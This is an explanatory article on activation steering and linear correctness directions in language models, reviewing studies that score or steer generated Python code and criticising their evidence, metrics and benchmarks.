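# Can activation steering make AI-generated code more reliable?

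## What activation steering is and how code is judged correct

Activation steering is a method for changing what a language model writes while the model is running. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next piece of text. Steering adds another list of numbers, a vector, to the activations at a chosen point and leaves the model's weights (the parameters set by training) unchanged. Researchers first used the method to make models more truthful, less toxic or more willing to refuse a request. More recently, they have asked whether it can also make models write correct programs more often. Most experiments on this question so far use small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and short Python programming tasks.

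The question matters in practice because models write a good deal of production code (30% of Google's by 2025, according to *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025)) and often get it wrong. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, 53% of the Java problems and 45% of the database queries, while GPT-4o-mini solved 51%, 56% and 21%. Stronger models have come out since, but none has eliminated these errors.

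A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) it writes, but these probabilities are a poor warning of errors in the code. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) examined thousands of single-line completions and found that only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B, an open model, assigns a higher probability to a function that loops over the odd positions than to the correct one. This is presumably because probability reflects how common a piece of code is, and some mistakes are very common.

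A model's output is a poor guide to whether its code is correct, but it does carry some information. Bouchard and colleagues scored several signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The length-adjusted probability of the whole program reached only 0.58 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, and 0.53 to 0.55 for two Gemini models on database queries. A score based only on the token where the model was least certain did much better on Python, at 0.77 to 0.80 across the five models. The hope behind steering is that the activations carry more information about correctness than the output does, in a form that one can manipulate.

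### Activations, directions and the steering formula

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, produces code one token at a time. It first looks up each token of the prompt in a table and gets back a list of numbers, a few thousand of them in models of the size discussed here. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update in two steps and adds it to what was already there. In the notation of Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, with z_k for the list that enters layer k:

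z_attn = z_k + Attn(Norm(z_k))

z_(k+1) = z_attn + MLP(Norm(z_attn))

Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token's list separately, and Norm rescales the numbers. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so a running total passes from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and "activation" below means its value at a given layer and token. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, either by always taking the most likely ("greedy" decoding) or by drawing at random, then appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again. A wrong operator early in a function therefore becomes part of the input for every later token.

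A single number in an activation seldom means anything by itself. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, mention one artificial neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents far more properties than it has numbers to store them in, so the properties overlap. A direction, which is a particular mixture of all the numbers, does seem to carry meaning. Under the linear representation hypothesis, many properties of a text each have their own direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more of the property is present. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so each property can vary with little effect on the rest.

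Decent evidence supports this picture for properties such as toxicity and refusal. Correctness is a less obvious candidate, because the same ten lines of Python can be right for one task and wrong for another. A direction for correctness would have to capture how the program relates to the task, not just how the code looks.

If such a direction exists, the steering step is one line of arithmetic:

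x' = x + αv

Here x is the activation, v is the direction, and α (alpha) is the steering strength. For an example with three numbers instead of thousands, let x = (2, 1, −1) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add) measures how far x extends along v, which is 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4. With α = 2, the new activation is (2, 1, −1) + (1.2, 0, 1.6) = (3.2, 1, 0.6). Its dot product with v is 1.92 + 0.48 = 2.4, an increase of exactly α.

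Suppose two other properties have the directions (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The reading along (0, 1, 0) stays at 1 because that direction is at right angles to v. The direction (1, 0, 0) is not at right angles to v, so the reading along it rises from 2 to 3.2, an unintended change known here as leakage. In a real model, other directions are only almost at right angles to v, so their readings all change a little, and all later layers then work on the altered activation. A larger α increases both the wanted property and the leakage.

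The simplest way to get the steering vector v is to record activations for pairs of contrasting inputs and average the differences, as Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) describe in their lecture notes, *Steering*.

Another source of directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations in a form that is easier to interpret. Its encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and sets every result below a learned threshold to zero. This produces a list a(x) that is much longer than x (eight times as long in the SAEs that Tahimic and Cheng used) but has few nonzero entries, called active features. The decoder then rebuilds x as SAE(x), a weighted sum of directions, one for each active feature. Training minimises ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each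 active feature. A feature trained this way tends to have one recognisable meaning, though not always. To steer with an SAE, one picks a feature and uses its decoder direction as v. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers with SAE features to make a model's text less toxic.

### What counts as correct

In this field, a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests for a stated task, where each test runs the program on some input and checks the output. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly, because two very different programs can do the same thing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on textual similarity to the reference solution. A mathematical proof that the program works on every input would be better than tests, but nobody has a way to produce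 one for arbitrary tasks.

The definition is only as good as the tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a function that ChatGPT wrote for the task of returning, in sorted order and without repeats, the elements that two lists share. In shortened form:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
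```

The third line sorts the shared elements, but the last line turns them into a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python, so the sorting is lost. The function still returns the right answer on the original test inputs, such as [2, 3] for [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], because standard Python happens to return very small whole numbers from a set in ascending order. But when both inputs are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

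Liu and colleagues built a system, EvalPlus, to find such cases automatically. It had ChatGPT write awkward inputs, mutated these into many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. Across 26 models, pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model got. If a steering experiment reports a gain of a few points on weak tests, steering may only have produced more functions like the one above.

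The standard score is pass@1, the share of tasks whose single generated solution passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues define the general form, pass@k, as the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, they generate n programs for each task, count the c that pass, compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), and average over tasks. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of tasks with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts. So a model can often write a correct program that it doesn't produce on its first attempt, and steering could make such programs more likely.

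Most of the experiments draw their tasks from a handful of public collections:

- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short Python tasks at the level of a beginning programmer, with three tests each.
- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python tasks, each of which gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do.
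- HumanEval+ keeps the 164 tasks and raises the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1.
- MBPP+ keeps a smaller, hand-checked set of the MBPP tasks (378 in the version that Ribeiro and colleagues used) and has 35 times as many tests, by EvalPlus's own count.
- *BigCodeBench* has 1,140 tasks that call on 139 software libraries, with an average of 5.6 tests each, and is the nearest of the five to everyday programming.

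MBPP prompts show the model the same tests that will grade its code, a leak that *PaT* (2026) flags as a problem for any method that selects or refines programs. Austin and colleagues checked whether their models were just copying answers from the visible tests, and found that, with occasional exceptions, the solutions also passed tests the models had not seen. Still, a steering direction might raise the MBPP score by making the model attend more closely to the tests in the prompt, which would help little when a user supplies none.

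### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Work on steering and code tends to run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Correctness can be read from activations. Given the numbers inside the model, a simple classifier can tell better than chance whether a program is right, or whether the one to come will be.
2. Changing activations changes correctness. If one adds the direction during generation, some programs that would have failed now pass, and a random direction of the same size does not do as well.
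3. Steering improves a working system. With everything counted, including the programs it breaks, more tasks end in correct code than with the unsteered model and the cheap remedies that a programmer already has.

A model's activations can predict whether its code will be correct even if changing them doesn't improve the code. Suppose that the activations at the end of a prompt mostly reflect how hard the task is. A classifier would predict failure quite well from them, because hard tasks produce more failures, but pushing them toward "easy" would not make the task any easier. Tahimic and Cheng allow for this possibility by searching the SAE features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, twice. For prediction, they look for features whose strength differs most between tasks the model gets right and tasks it gets wrong. For steering, they look for features that switch on mainly for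 one group and not the other. The two searches returned different features.

A more common mistake is to assume that if steering changes whether code is correct, it also improves correctness overall. Steering also affects tasks the model would have got right, and it can break some of them. In a hypothetical case, a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, and steering repairs 6 of the 30 failures (20%) but breaks 7 of the 70 successes (10%). The direction affects correctness and repairs failures at twice the rate it breaks successes, yet pass@1 falls from 70% to 69%.

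## Finding a direction that separates correct from incorrect code

Researchers usually find a steering vector for correctness by comparing a model's activations on programs that work with its activations on programs that don't. They can also use the direction that separates the two groups to score new programs without running them, and much of the work on code has tested this use.

### The procedure

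Ribeiro and Devanbu worked out the procedure for code in December 2025, adapting a method that other researchers had used to find a direction for truthfulness. It has six steps:

1. Collect contrast pairs. Each pair holds two programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect. The correct one is the benchmark's own reference solution, and the incorrect one is a failed attempt by some language model.
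2. Label the programs by running the task's tests.
3. Choose the prompt wording. The model reads the task and the program without writing anything. A neutral prompt contains only those two things. A "concept" prompt also asks the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code, and breaks off just where the model would give its verdict. A "function" prompt tells the model to write a correct (or incorrect) implementation and then shows the matching program. This gives the label away, so it can only serve for estimating the direction, never for testing it.
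4. Choose which token to read. The last token has had access to everything before it. The alternative is to average the activations over the whole response.
5. Estimate a direction from the pairs, separately at each layer.
6. Choose a layer. On tasks held back from step 5, check at each layer how often the correct program in a pair gets the higher score, and keep the best layer. The final accuracy then comes from a third set of tasks, since a layer chosen on the test set itself would look better than it is.

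Very little data is needed. For HumanEval, Ribeiro and Devanbu estimated each direction from 15 tasks and chose the layer on another 15.

### Two ways to estimate the direction

Write h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ for the activations on the correct and incorrect programs of pair i, at one layer, with n pairs in all. The mean difference is

v = (1/n) Σ h⁺ᵢ − (1/n) Σ h⁻ᵢ

The other common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation in a set of vectors. It starts from the differences dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ, subtracts their average d̄, and takes

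v = the vector u of length 1 that maximises Σ (u · (dᵢ − d̄))²

This u is the first principal component. Since −u does equally well, a further step picks the sign that gives most correct programs the higher scores. With either method, the score of a new program x is its projection onto the direction:

s(x) = σ (h(x) · v) / ‖v‖

Here σ is the sign (+1 or −1) from that last step, and is always +1 for the mean difference. The score has no natural cut-off, so it can rank several programs for one task but can't show on its own whether any of them is correct.

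Both methods can pick the wrong direction, as a toy example with two numbers per activation shows. The first number tracks correctness and the second tracks program length. Suppose that subtracting the incorrect program's activation from the correct one's gives (1, 4), (1, −4) and (1, 0) for three pairs. The mean difference is (1, 0), which is exactly the correctness direction, but the first principal component is (0, 1), which is pure length, because length varies most. If correct programs are instead always longer, with differences (1, 3), (1, 5) and (1, 4), the mean difference is (1, 4), which is mostly length.

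So PCA loses correctness when something else varies more, while the mean difference dilutes it with anything else that regularly separates the two groups. PCA has the advantage when correctness accounts for most of the variation, because it then discards the rest as noise. It has another weakness, though. Subtracting d̄ removes whatever all the pairs have in common, which could be correctness itself. (This does no harm if one computes about half of the differences the other way round, since d̄ is then close to zero.)

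### Picking the correct program out of four

Ribeiro and Devanbu applied PCA to the last token's activations, using a neutral prompt to estimate the direction and a concept prompt to test it. They tried this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral, a general model, and Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder, which specialise in code. Each test question combined the reference solution to a task with three failed attempts by other models. The program with the highest score counted as the choice, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

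They compared the direction with two kinds of confidence, likelihood and stated confidence. Likelihood is the average log-probability the model assigns to the program's tokens. For stated confidence, the model either rates the program's correctness on a seven-level scale or judges it true or false. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, using the better of the two versions of stated confidence.

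| Model | Benchmark | Likelihood | Stated confidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | BigCodeBench | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen | BigCodeBench | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| CodeLlama | BigCodeBench | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 |
| OpenCoder | BigCodeBench | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 |
| Mistral | HumanEval | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen | HumanEval | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 |
| CodeLlama | HumanEval | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 |
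| OpenCoder | HumanEval | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The direction did better in all eight cases, each time by a statistically significant margin. It is still wrong about half the time, but it contains information that the model's output doesn't.

It is less clear that the information is about correctness. The right answer was always the reference solution and the wrong answers were always model-written, so a direction that separated only the two sources would still score well. The likelihood column suggests that the sources are easy to tell apart. Random guessing would get 25% on BigCodeBench, but choosing the most likely answer gets about 5%, so it almost never picks the reference solution. Presumably models assign higher probability to model-written code, whether or not it works.

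### Ranking a model's own samples

A second experiment by Ribeiro and Devanbu avoids this problem because all the candidates for a task come from the same model. Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 1, which makes the samples diverse, and the researchers used the direction to rank them without running any tests. They compared the results with ordinary pass@1, measured on a single program written at temperature 0.2, which keeps the output closer to the model's most likely one. They also compared the direction with RankEF, a separate ranking model trained on the results of running thousands of programs. Reproducing RankEF took 172 hours of computing, while fitting the direction took under four seconds.

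On HumanEval, the best version of the direction achieved an average relative gain over pass@1 of 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for RankEF. On BigCodeBench, the direction's average relative gain was 51.1%, compared with 32.5% for choosing randomly among the ten samples.

Random choice can beat pass@1 by a third only if it gets more than one attempt per task. Ribeiro and Devanbu don't say how they averaged, but the figures fit an average over shortlists of one to five programs, where a task counts as solved if any program on the list passes. If each sample had an independent 7% chance of passing, pass@1 would be 7%, but at least one program in a random shortlist of five would pass 30% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵). Much of the 51.1% therefore comes from having more attempts, and the direction contributes the margin over random choice.

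For a user who wants one program, the first place in the ranking is what counts. These are the percentages of HumanEval tasks solved by a single program, with the best of three fitted directions for each model:

| Model | Pass@1 | Random choice of ten | RankEF | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.7 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen | 85.1 | 64.5 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| CodeLlama | 41.3 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
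| OpenCoder | 78.5 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 80.2 |

Averaged over the four models, choosing a sample with the direction solves 60.5% of tasks, compared with 59.9% for pass@1. Choosing this way is better than choosing at random from the ten samples, but samples at temperature 1 are often worse to begin with, which cancels most of the benefit. Using the best of three directions also makes the method look better than it is. With the direction estimated from MBPP+ tasks, Qwen solved only 28.1%, less than half of what random choice achieved.

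Choosing the top-ranked program worked even less well on BigCodeBench. OpenCoder's best direction reached 8.4%, against a pass@1 of 11.4%. The directions estimated from BigCodeBench itself had picked the reference solution more than half the time in the four-way test, but here they did worse than random choice for all four models (1.4% against 3.5% for Mistral, for example). This would be expected if the directions partly captured where a program came from. The evidence is thin, since Mistral's gap amounts to about eight tasks out of 367, and some of these directions did much better on longer shortlists. Qwen's reached 16.9% with five programs, against a pass@1 of 7.4%. Few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant.

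### How much depends on the recipe

The 2025 experiments used one combination of method, wording and token. In August 2026, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, a follow-up by Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, tried 576 configurations on the same four-way test. These covered every combination of two estimation methods, two token choices, three prompt wordings for estimation and two for testing, three sources of contrast pairs, two test benchmarks and the same four models.

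On BigCodeBench, the original recipe scored only about 40% to 43% in the new runs. The mean difference, averaged over the response with neutral prompts throughout, scored 73.5% for Mistral, 77.4% for Qwen, 71.2% for CodeLlama and 74.8% for OpenCoder. When the direction used the last token instead, with everything else unchanged, accuracy dropped to between 48% and 54%.

The preference is reversed on HumanEval, where the mean-difference direction scored 65% to 75% at the last token and 50% to 64% averaged over the response. The best configuration also differed by model. The choices interact too. On BigCodeBench, a mean-difference direction taken from concept prompts at the last token scored 63% to 69% when the test prompt also used the concept wording, but 37% to 55% when the test prompt was neutral. Only the choice of mean difference over PCA was generally better on both benchmarks.

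The source of the contrast pairs mattered most on BigCodeBench, where it explained 75% of the variation in accuracy. Mistral's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 36.3% when the pairs came from MBPP+, and to 24.6%, no better than guessing, when they came from a small set of tasks that a language model had made up. On HumanEval, the source explained only 18% of the variation, and some directions transferred without losing accuracy. With neutral prompts and the last token, the mean difference from MBPP+ pairs scored 79.1% for Qwen and 71.0% for OpenCoder, slightly better than the directions from HumanEval's own pairs (74.5% and 65.4%). MBPP+ and HumanEval both contain short, self-contained functions, while BigCodeBench tasks use outside libraries, so a direction may transfer only between similar kinds of tasks.

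The directions with the best BigCodeBench scores had the advantage of being fitted on about a tenth of the benchmark's own tasks, using failed attempts by the same three models that supplied the wrong answers in the test. A programmer with a new kind of task would get results closer to the MBPP+ figures.

### Pairs that differ only in the bug

A reference solution and an independent failed attempt differ in many ways besides correctness, such as algorithm, layout and variable names. Ribeiro and colleagues expected pairs without these differences to give a cleaner direction. They created mutants by introducing one small bug at a time into reference solutions, using 20 types of edit, such as replacing == with != or deleting a statement. They kept only the mutants that failed the tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

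A direction from such pairs reached 83.3% accuracy on unseen pairs of the same kind for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval. On the ordinary four-way test, it did worse than the direction from the same benchmark's failed attempts. On HumanEval the gap was only about five points, and the mutant direction still beat the directions from MBPP+ and made-up tasks. On BigCodeBench it did worse than all three other directions. The table shows the accuracy of mean-difference directions in percent, averaged over all wordings, token choices and models.

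| Source of the contrast pairs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts, same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Failed attempts, MBPP+ | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Made-up tasks | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| One-bug mutants, same benchmark | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Mutants plus rewritten mutants | 19.0 | 48.5 |

Part of the BigCodeBench failure comes from the choice of layer. The layer that best separates a program from its mutant differs from the one that best separates independent attempts. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own questions raised the mutant direction's score from 19.6% to 32.9%. But even at the best possible layer, that direction reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction from failed attempts.

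Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is different from judging an independent attempt. A program and its damaged copy are nearly identical, so the direction only has to detect that one spot looks wrong. An independent attempt may use the wrong algorithm even though every line looks natural. The edits used to damage the copies also may not resemble the mistakes that models make, since few models would write "return None" at the end of an otherwise finished function.

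The direction from failed attempts may owe some of its 56.7% accuracy to recognising the source of a program. Mutant pairs offer no such cue, because a mutant is almost identical to the reference solution. In the last row of the table, another language model (a larger Qwen) had lightly rewritten some of the mutants with the bug intact, so the incorrect programs were partly model-written, but accuracy on BigCodeBench still didn't recover. This is some evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a light rewrite keeps most of the original's structure. A better test would offer correct and incorrect programs by the same model in the four-way format.

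### Reading errors from attribution graphs

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a much more detailed method than a single direction on Gemma-2-2B. It replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders and reproduce each MLP's output from a few active features. It then computes how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. These contributions are the links in an attribution graph, and the features are its nodes. The method builds one graph for each line of code and summarises it in numbers, such as how many features are active, how densely they connect, and how much of the influence passes through parts of the computation that the transcoders don't capture. A classifier made of decision trees then uses these numbers to predict whether the line is correct.

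On MBPP tasks in Python, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80. It reached 0.72 on C++ and 0.68 on Java versions of the tasks, while methods based on output probabilities or simpler internal measures scored between 0.43 and 0.59. For Python programs of about 30 lines, it reached nearly 0.92. When He and colleagues trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, its AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, which only weakly supports their claim that signs of an error are shared across languages.

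The classifier is still far too noisy to be a practical detector, because to catch 95% of the incorrect Python lines it would also have to flag 78% of the correct ones. The labels came from GPT-4o's judgement of each line and not from tests, so the classifier may partly predict which lines GPT-4o would label incorrect, even when the code is correct. He and colleagues also didn't compare the graphs with a simple linear probe on the same activations, so it is unknown whether the graphs improve detection.

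CodeCircuit changes the model's internal activity as well as reading it. In a binary search function, Gemma wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1", an error that can make the loop run forever. Using the graph, He and colleagues identified one feature in the middle layers, which they interpret as a habit of greedy matching. When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again, it wrote the correct line. This shows that a change inside the model can repair a bug, but it is one example. He and colleagues mention other successes but don't report how many there were, or how many correct programs the same change would break.

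### From scoring programs to steering them

It is hard to predict from these experiments how well a correctness direction would steer, for two reasons. First, Ribeiro and Devanbu read activations after the model had seen a complete program, including any bug. Steering has to act while the program is still being written, and the direction may not mean the same thing halfway through a function. Second, incidental differences between correct and incorrect programs do more harm in steering than in ranking. If the mean difference partly reflects program length and coding style, a ranking based on it is a little less accurate, but adding the same vector during generation would push the model toward longer programs in a different style.

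Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, deal with the timing by recording activations while the model writes its answers. They work with SAE features, as Tahimic and Cheng do, but choose them by correlation with the outcome. For feature i, let zᵢ be its strongest activation over the tokens of an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The correlation over many answers is

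rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) Var(y))

During generation, they add the decoder directions of the features with the highest positive rᵢ, each multiplied by the feature's average activation on right answers. One version of the method then tests each feature by adding it on held-out questions, and keeps only those that raise accuracy. A feature that only correlates with right answers should fail this test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also argues that statistical selection alone is not optimal for steering, and reports better steering after adding features with similar representations.

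CorrSteer has not shown that this works for code, because none of its eight benchmarks tests code. On Gemma-2-2B, the version that adds one feature per layer raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2% to 55.5%, and it made the model refuse more harmful requests. The benchmark most like programming was GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, and all three versions lowered accuracy on it, from 54.4% to 53.6%, 53.1% and 40.3%. In the worst case, steering made an average of 326 right answers wrong and corrected 42 wrong ones. Cho and colleagues think that multi-step reasoning needs different steering at different steps, which a fixed vector can't provide. The same problem could well arise in code, because a program is also a long answer in which each line depends on earlier ones.

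Researchers could run the intervention check on code, using test results as y. The main obstacle may be getting enough data. Cho and colleagues got stable results only with about 4,000 samples, more than three times the number of tasks in HumanEval and MBPP combined. Using several programs per task would provide enough samples, but they would be less varied than programs for 4,000 different tasks.

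## Adding the correctness direction during generation

To steer with a correctness direction, researchers have to choose the layer and tokens at which to add it, how strongly to add it, and whether to use one vector or several. Teams have made different choices, and their results on short Python tasks range from breaking more programs than they repaired to gains of more than 10%.

### Layer, tokens and strength

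A direction is specific to one layer, because every layer changes the contents of the residual stream. Researchers often steer at the layer where the direction best separates correct from incorrect code, but by then the model may already have made its choice. They can add the vector only at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any code, or at every token of the answer. Steering at every token has more influence, but it also disturbs the many tokens that needed no correction.

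A strength of 29 can be large in one model and small in another, because the length of activations (the square root of the sum of their squared numbers) differs between models. Some researchers therefore set the strength as a fraction of that length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which steers models toward true answers to general questions, varies the strength in steps of 5% of the average length, up to 25% in either direction. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) steer a code model with a vector 40% as long as the average activation.

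*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva) points out that adding a vector both turns the activation toward the vector's direction and changes the activation's length. In the earlier example, where x = (2, 1, −1) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), steering with α = 2 shrinks the angle between the activation and v from 81° to 45° and increases the activation's length from 2.4 to 3.4. At α = 20, the activation becomes (14, 1, 15), which points in nearly the same direction as v.

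The extra length matters because the Norm step rescales the activation before each part of a layer uses it. If Norm rescales to length 1, the second number in the example falls from 0.41 without steering to 0.05 at α = 20, even though adding v doesn't change it before Norm. In a real model, that number might help the model track which variable holds the running total. With enough steering, the input to the later layers is almost entirely v.

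Steering can degrade the text a model generates. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering with an SAE feature at constant strength often made a model repeat a single word, and proposed reducing the strength with each token. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) also reports that stronger steering can make the output of code models worse. Small errors matter more in code than in prose because one odd token can stop a program from running.

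Using more vectors doesn't seem to help much. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a project to make a Llama model bring up the Eiffel Tower, got only marginal benefits from steering several related features instead of one well-chosen feature. Xie also prefers a single feature, because many of the top-ranked ones represented things like punctuation. The choice of feature matters more. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features by how much amplifying them changes the model's output. Dropping low-scoring features made steering two to three times as effective. None of these three studies was about code correctness, but the last is relevant to the next experiment, which chose its features only by when they were active.

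### Steering Gemma with one feature

Tahimic and Cheng's experiment, from October 2025, used the MBPP tasks and the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which was not trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a task description, three tests and the line "# Solution:". The model wrote one program per task with greedy decoding. Without steering, 29.9% of the programs passed. They used 50% of the tasks to choose features, 10% to set the steering strength, and 40% to measure the effects.

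They recorded the SAE features at the last token of the prompt, in all 26 layers, and discarded any feature that was active on more than 2% of a sample of general text. To find features that predict success, they used the t-statistic

t = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(σ⁺²/N⁺ + σ⁻²/N⁻)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a feature's nonzero activations, N is the number of tasks, and the signs mark tasks that the model went on to solve (+) or fail (−). To find features for steering, they used the separation score

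s = f⁺ − f⁻

where f is the share of tasks on which the feature is active at all. A score of 1 would mean a perfect switch, on for every solved task and off for every failed one. The highest score went to a feature in layer 16, with s = 0.221. In other words, the share of tasks on which it was active was 22 percentage points higher among solved tasks than among failed ones, which is a long way from a switch.

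Both scores compare different tasks rather than correct and incorrect programs for the same task, and they use activations from before the model has written any code. The top-scoring feature could therefore just mark the kinds of task that Gemma usually solves. The search also covered several hundred thousand features, so some could score well by chance. Finding out whether the feature is useful requires steering the model with it on new tasks.

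To set the strength, Tahimic and Cheng tried values at intervals of 10 and then narrowed the range around the best one. They chose 29 because it had the highest correction rate, without considering how many passing programs it broke. They ran this search on a tenth of MBPP, or about 97 tasks, of which Gemma would fail about 68. If steering repairs 4% of failures, they were comparing strengths based on only about three repaired programs.

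On the tasks held back for measurement, steering repaired 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the passing ones. These percentages are consistent with 11 repairs among 272 failing programs and 17 breakages among 116 passing ones, so steering broke more programs than it repaired. With the same feature and strength, steering repaired 2.93% of the failing programs from the instruction-trained version of Gemma.

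One of the repairs was in a task about counting how often each character occurs in a string. Without steering, Gemma wrote this:

```python
def char_frequency(string):
    return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)
```

Gemma's unsteered function lists the characters and gives each a count of zero. With steering, Gemma wrote a longer function that goes through the string and counts how often each character appears, as the task requires. Steering fixed what the code does, not just its layout, even though the tokens that the feature most directly makes more likely are spaces, tabs and comment marks. Steering toward line breaks and indentation may have made a one-line shortcut less likely, and here the longer program happened to be correct. Tahimic and Cheng didn't test this explanation.

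They also tried to steer toward incorrect code, using the feature with the highest separation score in the other direction. This time they searched for a strength that broke programs while leaving most of their tokens the same, and the search selected 287. The steered model then wrote the digit 8 repeatedly. At that strength, even a control feature that did not distinguish solved from failed tasks ruined the output, so the result shows the effect of excessive strength and is not evidence about errors in code.

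### The shift of attention toward the tests

Tahimic and Cheng measured how steering changed the model's attention at the layer where they applied it. They compared how much attention the last prompt token gave to the description, the tests and the "# Solution:" line. Steering toward correct code raised the tests' share by 14.60 percentage points, and steering toward incorrect code lowered it by 12.69. The description's share fell in both cases, by no more than 8 points. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests, and they advise programmers to put concrete test examples in their prompts ahead of long descriptions.

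Attention to the tests rose under steering that broke more programs than it repaired, and fell in the other condition, where the model could only write eights. These measurements do not show that attention to the tests causes the repairs. Showing that would require raising the attention directly, or removing the tests from the prompt and checking whether the repairs disappear. Removing the tests would also show whether steering still repairs programs when users supply no tests.

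### Removing the direction, and repairs by chance

If the model needs a direction in order to write correct code, taking the direction away should do damage. Tahimic and Cheng tested this by editing the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

W_new = W − W dᵀd

where d is the feature's direction, written as a row of numbers with length 1. The subtraction takes out the part of each update that lies along d, so these matrices can no longer write in that direction.

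Removing the correct-steering direction caused 83.6% of the programs that had passed to fail, compared with 19.0% when the control feature's direction was removed. The gap is far too large to be chance, and Tahimic and Cheng take this as proof that the direction is necessary for generation. But the damaged outputs were mostly comments or empty strings, so the model was usually failing to write any code at all. Together with the feature's effect on spaces and tabs, this suggests that the direction has to do with starting and laying out a program, whether or not the program is correct.

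Removing the control feature also repaired 5.5% of the failing programs, more than the 4.04% that steering repaired. The control feature had no connection with correctness, so these repairs must be accidents. At many points in a program, two tokens are almost tied, say "<" at 41% and "<=" at 40%. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely one, but a small disturbance anywhere in the model can reverse their order, and all the code that follows then builds on the other token. This repairs the program if the model was about to choose the wrong token, and breaks it if the model was about to choose the right one.

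A correction rate of 4% is not by itself evidence that a direction carries information about correctness. The comparison with the removal experiment is rough, since removal changes the whole model and steering changes one layer. Tahimic and Cheng also steered with the control feature at strength 29, which is a better comparison. But that feature comes from layer 1, where activations may have a different length, so steering at the same strength may change them by a different proportion. They report p < 0.001 for the correction rate, but this means little if the comparison is with the unsteered model, whose correction rate is zero by definition, since any repair would exceed that.

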